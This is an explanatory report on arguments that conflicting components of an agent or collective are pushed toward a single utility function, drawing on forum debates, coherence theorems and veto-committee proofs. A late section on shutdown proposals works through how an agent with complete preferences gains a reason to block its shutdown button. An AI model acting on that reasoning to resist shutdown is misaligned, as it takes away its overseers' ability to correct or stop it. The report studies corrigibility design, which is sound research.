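# Why conflicts among the components of a collective push it toward a single utility function

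## What the claim says and where it comes from

Many systems have parts that want different things, such as a married couple, a company whose departments compete for the budget, or a person who wants both to stop smoking and to have a cigarette. An artificial intelligence (AI) may be another example. This report calls such a system a collective and each part with its own preferences a component, though many writers say "subagent". Components that disagree can waste a lot of effort undoing each other's work, which gives each of them a reason to agree on a joint plan or take control. Some writers on AI hold that either change leads to a collective that pursues one consistent goal. The collective then acts as though it had a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes always have higher numbers.

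A compact statement of the claim appeared in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why so many people in AI safety expect an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, to have one permanent ultimate goal. Humans do not seem to have one. Their goals change over the years, often with their approval, and their abilities can serve many different goals. nostalgebraist granted that an AI which already had a fixed goal would protect it. Another contributor illustrated this with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer because he does not want to kill anyone. This explains why a fixed goal would last, but not where it would come from, which is what nostalgebraist wanted to know.

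Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that an agent whose goals change over time is much like a group of agents who exist at the same time and fight over resources. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and human-Alice and werewolf-Alice have very different goals. Human-Alice keeps turning on a switch that werewolf-Alice keeps turning off, and both use up resources. Once human-Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or brainwash her other self. The two could also agree to become a single new optimiser whose goal is a compromise between theirs. Bensinger expects both to prefer this to continuing the fight.

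As an illustration, suppose each Alice assigns a utility of 10 to a month in which the switch is always where she wants it, and 0 to a month in which it never is. If each controls the body for half the month, she gets 5 from her own half and loses, say, 2 to the work of reversing what the other has done. That leaves her with 3, which is her fallback if they don't reach an agreement.

Suppose instead that they toss a coin once and leave the switch permanently in the position it selects. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for each of them. Both prefer this to the 3 they get from the struggle. The toss is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available plan is better for one Alice and no worse for the other. Coins with other odds are efficient too. If the coin lands on "on"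 with probability *q*, human-Alice's expected utility is 10*q* and werewolf-Alice's is 10(1 − *q*), so both do better than in the struggle when *q* is between 0.3 and 0.7. Avoiding the waste of the struggle therefore gives both a reason to settle, but it doesn't determine which of these odds they should choose.

The same calculation applies to seizing control, which means gaining the power to decide for the collective without the others' consent. If trying to chain up the werewolf lowers human-Alice's utility by 1, succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the struggle as it was, her expected utility from the attempt is 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) − 1, or 2 + 7*p*. She prefers the attempt to the struggle if *p* is greater than one in seven, and to the fair coin if *p* is greater than three in seven. This is consistent with Bensinger's remark that the strongest agent in a group tends to try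 for control once the agents are strong enough and have enough options.

### The steps and what they assume

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Components with different goals undo some of each other's work, and this costs them time, money or effort that each would rather use for something else.
2. Each component therefore prefers at least some settlements to the struggle. It also prefers its own victory.
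3. A settlement puts a compromise goal in charge of the collective, while a victory puts the winner's goal in charge.
4. In both cases the collective now pursues one goal, and whoever or whatever is in charge has reason to keep it that way.

Conflicts push a collective toward a single utility function only if its components foresee the resulting waste, or at least notice it. If Alice had no memory of the full moon, she would just find the switch in the wrong position each month and turn it back. The components also need the power to change the collective. Human-Alice would have that power if she had a chain or a cure, but not if all she could do was regret what happened.

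They must also be able to keep an agreement. Once the coin has landed on "on", werewolf-Alice gets 0 from honouring the deal and 3 from resuming the struggle, so she gains by breaking it. Bensinger's merger avoids this problem because no separate werewolf remains to defect, but most real components cannot rewrite themselves and need another way to bind themselves to promises they will later want to break. Finally, each component must have reasonably stable preferences. If human-Alice changed her mind about the switch every week, a bargain with her would soon be out of date.

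Bensinger partly addressed the last of these. He argued that a person can want a stable goal without already having one, because all of the person's time-slices (the person as he or she is at each moment) will tend to agree that stability is best. They will disagree about whose goal should be the stable one, and that may prevent them from settling on any. Still, the argument shows how a wish for a single goal could arise in something that does not yet have one.

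Bensinger attributed the general form of the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of his institute. Yudkowsky expects goals to start out unstable and some optimisation process to stabilise them, because an optimiser with more stable goals has more influence over the future. That process might be the agent's own self-modification or the training that produces the agent. If it is training, the components don't have to consent.

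Elsewhere in the thread, a contributor described a similar process as a negotiation among values. Someone whose ordinary moral convictions are little help in choosing between charities considers adopting classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. The new value would help with that choice, but it would also apply to lying and stealing, which the old values already cover. The old values can modify it, confine it to the new questions or reject it. The contributor also held that sufficiently rational components should agree on a joint efficient policy, and that the whole system would then act as though it had a utility function. That last step is a mathematical claim, which the contributor did not prove.

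Not everyone in the thread expected unity. One answer suggested that a decentralised AI might develop an internal market for computing resources, and that this market would not necessarily face pressure to converge on a coherent utility function. The writer called this a guess and cited results in economics to support it. If the guess is right, components can eliminate much of their waste by trading, without sharing a goal.

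### Coherence arguments and the force they exert

The claim about components is related to older arguments about single agents. An agent is coherent if it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent is coherent in this sense exactly when its preferences between gambles meet four conditions. The agent must rank every pair of gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison must not change the ranking (independence). No outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (continuity).

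Arbital's tutorial *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with a doubt about why an AI should obey these conditions, since it has no reason to care what is popular in textbooks. The usual reply is that an agent that breaks them will follow a dominated strategy, which is one that does worse by the agent's own preferences than another available strategy. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives an example in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). Somebody prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Starting with an apple, this person will pay a little to exchange it for a quince, then pay again to exchange the quince for a pear, and again to exchange the pear for an apple. The person ends up with the same apple and less money to spend on fruit. Transitivity rules out such circular preferences. Completeness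 is harder to defend in this way, because an agent that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked can often avoid such losses.

Applied to AI, this reasoning goes back at least to Stephen Omohundro in 2008, according to Riley Harris's summary of *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales. Bales disputes every step, denying that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation amounts to maximising expected utility, and that people could predict what an expected utility maximiser would do.

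Grace takes a middle position. A flaw that exposes an agent to loss does not automatically go away, and AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to act on it without outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency in its preferences, which may be difficult if it lies in a logical relation among thousands of them. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. When all four conditions hold, Grace speaks of a "coherence force", but she adds that, for all anyone knows, it may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

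Three of the four conditions carry over easily to Alice, who has to notice the conflict, mind it enough to act, and have some means of changing herself. The fourth, keeping agreements, has no counterpart on Grace's list, because an individual who reforms doesn't usually have to worry that somebody else will undo the reform. The component version is stricter in that respect, though its condition about motivation may be weaker.

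### Grace's puzzle

In *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, Grace asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to reform. To an onlooker, the person with the fruit has lost money for nothing. But the person chose each exchange because it was an improvement, so the loss can also be described as a series of gains. Why should the agent act on the first description and ignore the second?

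Grace gave the example of an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will sell an apple for $1 and buy it back for $2, which leaves it a dollar poorer but, by its own indifferences, no worse off. It can also sell for $2 and buy back for $1, ending up a dollar richer and no better off. By repeating such trades, it can get from any combination of apples and dollars to any other without making a change it minds. The inconsistency spreads to other goods too. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple and also two. Grace compared this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent in this state can judge that more coherence would be better, and equally that less would be. She was not sure that every inconsistency spreads so far, and she noted that people seem to become more coherent over time in practice, but she had no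 explanation for why they do.

One commenter explained circular choices by, in effect, treating a person's preferences as components. Consider a choice among five lovely plates, the same five with ten ugly ones added, and five plates that are merely OK. Many people would plausibly take the larger set over the five lovely plates because it has more plates. They would take the OK plates over the larger set because the average quality is higher, and the lovely plates over the OK ones for the same reason, which completes a circle. The commenter traced it to two preferences, one for more plates and one for prettier plates, which come to mind in different comparisons. If somebody charged 25 cents for each exchange, the chooser would soon notice being worse off in every respect than three exchanges earlier. Both preferences are better satisfied if the chooser makes a habit of noticing when they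 conflict.

We can make this reply exact for Grace's own examples. Suppose one component values an apple at $1, another values it at $2, and both want money. If the first governs sales and the second governs purchases, the pair will sell an apple for $1 and buy it back for $2. Each component is then exactly a dollar worse off by its own consistent valuation. Buying the apple for $1 and selling it for $2 would instead leave each a dollar better off. So neither component shares the collective's indifference, which had made reform seem arbitrary.

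The fruit circle works the same way if three components decide by majority vote, a case known since the eighteenth century as Condorcet's paradox:

| Component | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | apple | pear | quince |
| B | pear | quince | apple |
| C | quince | apple | pear |

Two of the three members prefer apple to pear, two prefer pear to quince, and two prefer quince to apple. Although each member's ranking is consistent, the group will pay for every trade around this cycle and end up with the same fruit and less money. All three members think this is worse than not trading, so the loss is clear without a separate standard for the group.

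So I think the puzzle has an answer for collectives whose components are themselves consistent. If component A has circular preferences of its own, Grace's question arises again for A's own parts, and it goes away only if the analysis reaches parts that are consistent at least about the goods in dispute. Even then, the answer supports less than the full claim. A, B and C agree that they should stop paying to trade in circles, but each wants to stop at a different fruit. They could end the waste by keeping whatever fruit they already have, but that rule avoids losses without ranking the three fruits.

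### What a utility function leaves open

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour can count as maximising a utility function. For any agent, we can define a function that equals 1 when the agent does what it actually does in a given situation and 0 when it does anything else, where the situation includes the entire history of the world. The agent maximises this function perfectly. Even a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximises a function defined this way. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez summarises the reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so the existence of such a function does not make a system goal-directed. Fernandez considers the argument sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

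The point applies to Alice as well. An agent that liked the switch to alternate would also keep it on for half of the month and off for the other half. Judged by outward behaviour alone, the conflict over the switch is therefore already coherent and needs no reform.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that what goes on inside an agent matters too. She describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the time together. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose the destination. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a reason to change something, and their car will probably drive off sooner or later. Grace argues that the same can hold for a single agent if the mechanisms that produce its behaviour conflict with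 each other. Her reply depends on being able to say what an inner preference is apart from the behaviour it leads to, and she concedes that this is not entirely clear to her. Two people in a car can be asked what they want, but it is much harder to identify preferences in the drives of one person or the inner workings of an AI model.

Grace says the pressure toward coherence can come from outside the agent as well as from the agent itself. The people or processes that create an agent may have reasons to make it more coherent, and coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones. She guesses that an agent willing to trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to develop a taste for an elaborate sequence of trades. It would want roughly what it wanted before but waste less, like two people who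 stop taking turns driving toward different places. If she is right, becoming more coherent would rarely turn an agent into Shah's twitching robot, though that is logically possible.

A single utility function need not be simple, fixed or dangerous. A compromise between two Alices may treat every phase of the moon differently. Whether the function is fixed, which nostalgebraist had asked about, is a separate question, since an agent can have consistent preferences today and different ones next year. Whether it is dangerous depends on what the goal is and how much power the agent has. A compromise between two harmless components may well be harmless. As one contributor to the thread observed, a mind whose aims keep shifting can still pursue things that are useful for almost any aim.

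Components that are each coherent can still conflict with one another. Grace imagines an AI that values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and less on other days. These preferences are consistent, and the AI has no reason of its own to change them. But suppose its owner has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they could have done better, so the owner now has a reason to reform the AI.

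It is an open question how strong such reasons are in practice. Grace notes that after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, people still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where a common pattern of answers fits no utility function over the prizes.

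## How two people choosing a pizza can complete their shared preferences

Some committees change nothing unless every member agrees. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nobody can exploit such a committee, although it has no utility function. He imagined two members who must agree on a pizza. One wants pepperoni and is indifferent to mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and is indifferent to pepperoni. They will trade plain cheese for either topping, but they won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

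Each trade the committee accepts leaves no member worse off, so no series of trades can bring it back to its original pizza with less money. The person with the apple, the pear and the quince did lose money this way. The committee's preferences are still incomplete, because it neither prefers one of pepperoni and mushroom to the other nor considers them equally good. If it considered them equally good, it would trade its pepperoni pizza for a slightly larger mushroom one, but the member who wants pepperoni would refuse.

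Wentworth also showed that, with finitely many options, any preferences without cycles can be represented as those of a committee whose members each have a veto, provided it has enough members. His main example was financial markets. Traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, because someone would lose, so the market as a whole has no preference between distributions. He suggested that people, too, might resemble a committee more than a single maximiser.

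### Gains that a veto gives away

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that capable members would not put up with such a committee for long. Suppose two traders, Alice and Bob, receive two offers. Under the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Under the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have as many mushrooms as before. She could then give him a pepper, and each would be one pepper better off.

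This solution requires a private payment between the traders, but Soares thought they could do without one. Suppose Alice and Bob know they will get one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Even if they cannot pay each other, they can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes. Each then expects to gain $499,999.50, while a committee that vetoes any loss to a member would reject both offers and gain nothing.

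Wentworth had shown that others can't take resources from the committee. Soares objected that the committee still passes up resources it could have, which is also a dominated strategy. Wentworth conceded the point about capable traders, but he still thought that many real systems are only protected against exploitation. Soares offered the example of the pancreas and the thalamus, which won't start trading with each other over the body's energy supply, but he noted that pancreases don't threaten humanity's survival.

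Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, worked the reply into a general argument. They claim that members with vetoes have an incentive to sign contracts that turn the committee into a single utility maximiser. Their own pizza preferences serve as the example:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
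| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both like sausage best and cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about where anchovy ranks. If they have a mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy instead, John refuses. If they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David refuses.

No utility function for the pair fits this behaviour. The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so pepperoni would need a higher utility. But the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two, and treating "no preference" as a tie would give all three the same utility.

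### What the contract does

Under the contract, each person promises to stop blocking one kind of trade. John will allow trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David will allow trades from anchovy to pepperoni. Each gives up something he wants, but together the trades replace mushroom with pepperoni, which suits them both.

Suppose that on half of their evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom and anchovy half the time each. David's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and John's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy and pepperoni half the time each, and expected utility rises to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

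Suppose that they hold mushroom on only a quarter of their evenings. With vetoes, David's expected utility is 2.5 and John's is 1.25. If both give up their vetoes, John's rises to 2.5, but David's falls to 2.25 because he loses his anchovy three times as often as John loses his mushroom, so David would refuse to sign.

Under Wentworth and Lorell's remedy, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives his up with probability 1/3, decided by a single random draw when they sign the contract. The chance of anchovy on any evening is then 1/4 (mushroom evenings, when they always accept anchovy) plus 3/4 × 2/3 (anchovy evenings, if David has kept his veto), which equals 3/4, the same as before the contract. The remaining 1/4 chance, previously of mushroom, is now of pepperoni. This raises each person's expected utility by 0.25, to 2.75 for David and 1.5 for John.

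| Plan (David's utility, John's utility) | Mushroom on half of evenings | Mushroom on a quarter of evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2, 1.5 | 2.5, 1.25 |
| Both give them up | 2.5, 2 | 2.25, 2.5 |
| Only John gives his up | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only David gives his up | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.75, 2.75 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/3 | 2.83, 1.33 | 2.75, 1.5 |

The probability of 1/3 keeps the amount of anchovy constant, which makes it easy to see that nobody loses, but it is otherwise not special. If David gives up his veto with probability *r* in the second case, he expects 3 − 0.75*r* and John expects 1 + 1.5*r*. Both do better than with their vetoes whenever *r* is between 1/6 and 2/3. David wants *r* near 1/6 and John wants it near 2/3, so both have a reason to agree but must still bargain over *r*, as the two Alices do over their coin.

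They also have to keep the agreement. John will want his veto back the first time someone offers him anchovy for his mushroom, and David will want his back when the pepperoni arrives. The contract therefore needs a commitment, which is an arrangement that makes each of them stick to it when he would rather not.

### From two friends to any set of options

The general proof starts from the same pattern. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if there are three options A, B and C such that the system prefers B to A but does not rank C against either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

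Suppose the system adopts a preference for C over A with probability *p* and a preference for B over C with probability *q*. Raising *p* makes C more frequent, and raising *q* makes it less frequent. If setting both to 1 makes C less common than it was originally, we can keep *p* at 1 and lower *q* until C returns to its old frequency. If it makes C more common, we can keep *q* at 1 and lower *p* instead. A suitable value must exist because C's frequency changes continuously with *p* and *q*, so it passes through every intermediate level. With mushroom on a quarter of the evenings, setting both to 1 reduced anchovy from 3/4 to 1/4, and lowering *q* to 1/3 restored it to 3/4.

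At that point, C occurs as often as before, and B sometimes occurs in place of A. Any system with strongly incomplete preferences can thus improve its results by its own standards. However, getting B instead of A may affect which trades become possible later, so the values in the argument should include what each option can lead to.

The second half of the proof covers preferences that are not strongly incomplete. Options that the system doesn't rank against each other go in the same group. Suppose the system prefers *x*, in one group, to *y*, in another, and that *z* is in the same group as *y*. The system must rank *x* against *z*, because otherwise *x*, *y* and *z* would form the forbidden pattern. It can't prefer *z* to *x*, because it would then prefer *z* to *y*, and it has no preference between options in the same group. So it prefers *x* to *z*. Repeating this argument shows that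 the system prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second. The groups can therefore be ranked from worst to best, and a group's position in that ranking can serve as the utility of each option in it.

A system with strongly incomplete preferences always has a contract available that would improve its results, so it has a reason to change. Once its preferences are no longer strongly incomplete, a utility function describes its choices and it no longer has that reason to change. If arbitrary contracts are possible, only a breakdown in bargaining can leave the system with a dominated strategy.

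A reader objected that David's probability of 1/3 still wastes opportunities, because if the pair hold mushroom and get both offers in a row, they will end up with pepperoni only a third of the time. The reply was that the contract doesn't have to be the best one, since finding one better strategy is enough to show that a strategy is dominated. If the contract misses some gains, the pair have a reason to write another.

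The proof doesn't establish full coherence. It ranks pizzas, but a coherent agent must also have consistent preferences between gambles. One reader raised this about independence, the condition about mixing in a third gamble, and was told that the connection was unknown. The result can also fail when options differ only slightly. In the 1/3 contract, David keeps his veto two times out of three, and the pair then has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. With only five toppings, the proof can count this as a tie. But if the options also include a slightly larger pepperoni pizza that David still likes less than anchovy, strong incompleteness returns. The two would then need another contract, and perhaps many more.

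### Avoiding waste without a ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts that the veto rule leads to dominated strategies but denies that incomplete preferences do. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* he proposed an alternative he called the Caprice Rule. An agent following this rule rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something that ranks at least as high on each of its utility functions and higher on at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

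Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know that they can trade it for anchovy, and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, John blocks the first trade and they eat mushroom. The Caprice Rule forbids this, because they could get pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. So they take the anchovy, and can then keep it or trade it for pepperoni, since neither is better for both of them. They avoid mushroom, the dominated outcome, while leaving anchovy and pepperoni unranked.

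The Caprice Rule gives similar results for whole plans. In the case with mushroom on half the evenings, it excludes keeping both vetoes, which gives David 2 and John 1.5 when they could have 2.5 and 2. It allows the other three plans that don't use a random draw. In one of these, only John gives up his veto, and he gets 1 instead of the 1.5 he had when both kept theirs. A single mind with several utility functions may be able to accept this, but John would want to know which plan they would follow before he agreed to the rule. If they picked one of the three at random, David would expect 2.33 and John 1.83. Each would expect 1/6 more if they agreed to give up both vetoes. Two people who each maximise their own utility therefore have a reason to go beyond the Caprice Rule and settle on that plan, which fits the ranking pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom.

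*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalizes the objection. Its rule builds on one proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which eliminates every option that is worse than some other and then every option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen adds a condition for choices made over time, that the agent must not pick a plan that an equally acceptable plan beat at some earlier point. If David and John had pepperoni, exchanged it for anchovy and were then offered mushroom, comparing only anchovy and mushroom would give them no reason to refuse. The added condition requires them to refuse because they could have kept the pepperoni.

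Petersen proved that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. The result holds for several standard ways of planning ahead, and it also holds under uncertainty. One planning method requires the assumption that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it, but reasoning backwards from the end of the decision problem avoids this requirement. So an agent that is free to choose the rule by which it trades can avoid dominated strategies without maximising utility.

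### When the next offer is unknown

Wentworth replied that the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know in advance which trades will be available. When David and John are offered anchovy for their mushroom, they may not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth thought that small decision problems with a few known branches were a poor model of the world, and that the counterexamples might depend on an unstated assumption that most trades have no chance of happening.

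Thornley answered by including the uncertainty in the choice. Suppose there is an even chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow, and the pair intend to accept it. Taking the anchovy is then a gamble between pepperoni and anchovy, worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John. Keeping the mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so under the rule they should take the anchovy. If the chance of pepperoni is only a quarter, the gamble is worth 1.5 to John, so he would rather keep the mushroom. The rule then allows either choice, and by Thornley's definition neither is dominated.

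Another reader was not satisfied, and suggested that the pair should rule out keeping the mushroom. If they take the anchovy, they will end up either with pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom, or with anchovy, which they don't rank against it. So keeping the mushroom never turns out better by their shared preferences, and sometimes turns out worse.

Thornley answered that this standard leads to circular preferences, which everybody in the dispute wants to avoid. Suppose an agent doesn't rank pepperoni against anchovy, even if one of them is slightly larger or smaller than usual. It is offered a ticket for a small pepperoni pizza if a coin lands heads and a large anchovy pizza if it lands tails. By the reader's standard, an ordinary pepperoni pizza beats this ticket, since it is better on heads and unranked on tails. The ticket beats an ordinary anchovy pizza. The anchovy pizza beats a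 second ticket, for a small anchovy pizza on heads and a large pepperoni pizza on tails, and this second ticket beats the ordinary pepperoni pizza, which completes the circle. The reader later tried to show that an agent following the Caprice Rule would still pay to complete its preferences, but withdrew the argument after finding that it relied on a choice the rule excludes.

A single mind with incomplete preferences may be rationally required to prefer Wentworth and Lorell's contract. On evenings with mushroom the contract supplies anchovy, and on evenings with anchovy it may supply pepperoni. Neither change is an improvement by the shared preferences on its own evening, but the contract is an improvement over all the evenings, because the amount of anchovy stays the same and pepperoni replaces mushroom. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue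 that in conflicts of this kind preferences should follow the overall chances. If they are right, such a mind is required to prefer the contract. David and John don't need this principle, because each has his own utility function and can see that the contract raises its expected value.

The argument for completion is stronger for a committee of maximisers than for one agent with gaps in its preferences. Each committee member can measure what it loses by leaving a choice open, while an agent with gaps can follow a rule like Thornley's or Petersen's and lose nothing by its own preferences.

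### Forecasts, costs and foresight

Even for two maximisers, the contract depends on whether they agree about the future. Suppose David thinks they will hold mushroom on one evening in ten, while John thinks it will be one in two. If John gives up his veto for certain, David will sign only if the probability that he gives up his own is below about 0.22, and John will sign only if that probability is above 0.5, so no probability satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell note that different beliefs also make bets possible, and a side bet on how often David and John will hold mushroom might make the contract acceptable to both.

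A contract also needs two trades that can compensate each other. One reader imagined two people dying on a desert island and a boat with room for one. Neither will agree to the other's rescue, because no later offer can make up for being left behind. Wentworth answered that when a choice is irreversible, the trade back has no chance of occurring. The pair could still add a preference about that trade, but they would gain nothing by it.

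The effort of negotiating can outweigh the benefit of an agreement. In the case with mushroom on a quarter of the evenings, the 1/3 contract raises each person's utility by 0.25, so if working out the terms lowers it by 0.3, they will rationally keep their vetoes. They may also hide what they want. David can get a lower *r* by exaggerating his dislike of pepperoni, and if both exaggerate, they may fail to find a deal that would have suited them. A commenter compared this to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics. Roughly, the theorem is that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they will trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

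Wentworth and Lorell treat such unclaimed gains as a business opportunity, since anybody who arranges a contract that benefits all sides could charge for it. One reader imagined an entrepreneur approaching neighbours who veto one another's building projects, and offering each a promise to refrain from some vetoes with a carefully chosen probability. Wentworth and Lorell ask why, if economists are right that most markets can't be summarised by one utility function, nobody is getting rich by fixing this. The cost of designing and explaining the contracts is plausibly part of the answer. Wentworth and Lorell expected most of the work to be making the benefits obvious to ordinary people.

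The traders in the proof also behave oddly, because they look far enough ahead to sign a contract but then judge each offer only by the pizza being offered. People with more foresight might accept mushroom, which neither of them likes much, because the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians who will exchange sausage for it. The value of mushroom would then depend on how much time was left and how many vegetarians they expected to meet. Wentworth and Lorell think the argument survives if the contract sets a policy for all these circumstances instead of only ranking the toppings.

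Thornley saw a dilemma here. If the agent can foresee the trades, it can use the Caprice Rule and doesn't need to complete its preferences. If it can't, it won't know that it missed anything, so the loss won't prompt it to change. The second half is more convincing for a single agent than for a committee whose members compare their experiences at the end of the year. But even a short-sighted agent can face pressure from outside, whether from a designer who looks ahead, from evolution or from training. Thornley agrees that a designer could complete such an agent's preferences to improve its results, but adds that the designer could also decide not to.

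### Keeping an AI willing to be shut down

Thornley defended incomplete preferences because he wants to use them to build AI agents that pursue their goals competently and don't interfere when people decide to shut them down. An agent that cares when it is shut down has a motive to prevent shutdown or, in some cases, to cause it. Thornley would therefore train the agent to have preferences only between futures in which shutdown happens at the same time.

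A complete set of preferences does not allow this. Suppose an agent whose task is to earn money prefers a long future with $2 to a long future with $1. If it regards being shut down early as exactly as good as the long future with $1, it must prefer the long future with $2 to early shutdown. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. The pizza example has the same pattern, with anchovy in the place of early shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell's contract would close this kind of gap in an agent's preferences, and they concluded that either safety can't rest on incomplete preferences or somebody has to find a way around their argument.

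The proposal also needs a rule for gambles. Thornley's rule is to prefer one action to another if it yields at least as much in expectation for each possible time of shutdown, and more for some time. In his example, an agent can leave the button alone or block it. If it leaves the button alone, the probability of an early shutdown is 0.9, and the agent gets 1 if shutdown is early and 3 if it is late. If it blocks the button, the probability of an early shutdown is only 0.1, and the agent gets 0 if shutdown is early and 2 if it is late. An agent that maximised its expected total would block the button, because a late shutdown then becomes more likely and the expected total is 1.8 rather than 1.2. Under Thornley's rule, the agent leaves the button alone, because doing so yields more whether shutdown is early or late.

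Wentworth doubted that Petersen's results help with this. As he understands the rule, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. An agent that happened to pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed would then act to keep it unpressed. He argued that safety depends on what the agent does, not on how many plans it would have accepted at the start.

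Petersen's article had already addressed a similar worry with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anybody can predict where it will end up, but it chose the direction arbitrarily. Petersen replied to Wentworth that an agent which picks one such option today might pick the other if it faced the choice again, so we can't infer a complete set of preferences from its behaviour. The proposal needs an agent that sees no reason to move probability from one kind of future to the other, and for this the number of acceptable plans does matter. Petersen also proved a limit on how far preferences can fill in when the agent meets unforeseen options. If the options fall into separate classes, with everything ranked inside a class and nothing ranked between classes, at least as many options stay open as there are classes. But Petersen had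 not yet combined the rule with the rest of Thornley's conditions, so the proof doesn't establish that the complete design would leave the button alone.

Another participant raised a case like the one in which mushroom leads to anchovy and then to pepperoni. Suppose the agent can reach a better future of one kind only by passing through a future of the other kind, for example by letting itself be switched off after arranging to be switched on again later. It must then either give up the gain or take steps that affect the button. Petersen answered that the rule doesn't require the agent to complete the detour. But the rule does exclude staying put, so the possible gain can still influence how the agent behaves around the button.

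Thornley has acknowledged a further weakness. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill, but an agent with a gap has no such reason to protect the gap. It might not object to being given a preference for late shutdown, because its later choices would be no worse by its present standards. Thornley has considered training the agent to value its existing pattern of preferences but would not want to rely on this.

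Thornley has continued to develop the proposal, with a new version in September 2025, and people were still debating it in 2026. Some critics say that anybody who can build a capable agent with incomplete preferences can just as easily build one with complete preferences, which will often be simpler. That would make gaps in an agent's preferences optional, but it wouldn't show that an agent with gaps must lose them. Writing from May 2026 questions whether complete preferences are so dangerous in the first place. A utility function can cover an agent's whole history, including its own actions, as well as the resources it ends up with, so a perfectly coherent agent could still count tampering with the button as bad in itself. Thornley had considered training agents to have such an aversion and thought it worth trying, but he doubted that anyone could verify that the training had worked.

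## How two owners of one machine turn a bargain into a weighted sum

The contract between David and John gave them a common ranking of five toppings, but it did not determine which gambles they should accept as a pair. An older and stronger result by the economist John Harsanyi covers gambles. It identifies the only kind of utility function a group can have if it respects its members' preferences.

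Suppose two people own a machine together and have to agree on what it will do. They can choose among four plans:

| Plan | Utility to the first owner | Utility to the second owner |
|---|---|---|
| The machine does only the first owner's jobs | 10 | 0 |
| The machine does only the second owner's jobs | 0 | 10 |
| The machine does jobs that are useful to both | 6 | 6 |
| The machine keeps switching between their jobs | 4 | 4 |

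We can write each plan as a pair of numbers, so that (6, 6) is the compromise and (4, 4) is the plan that wastes time on switching.

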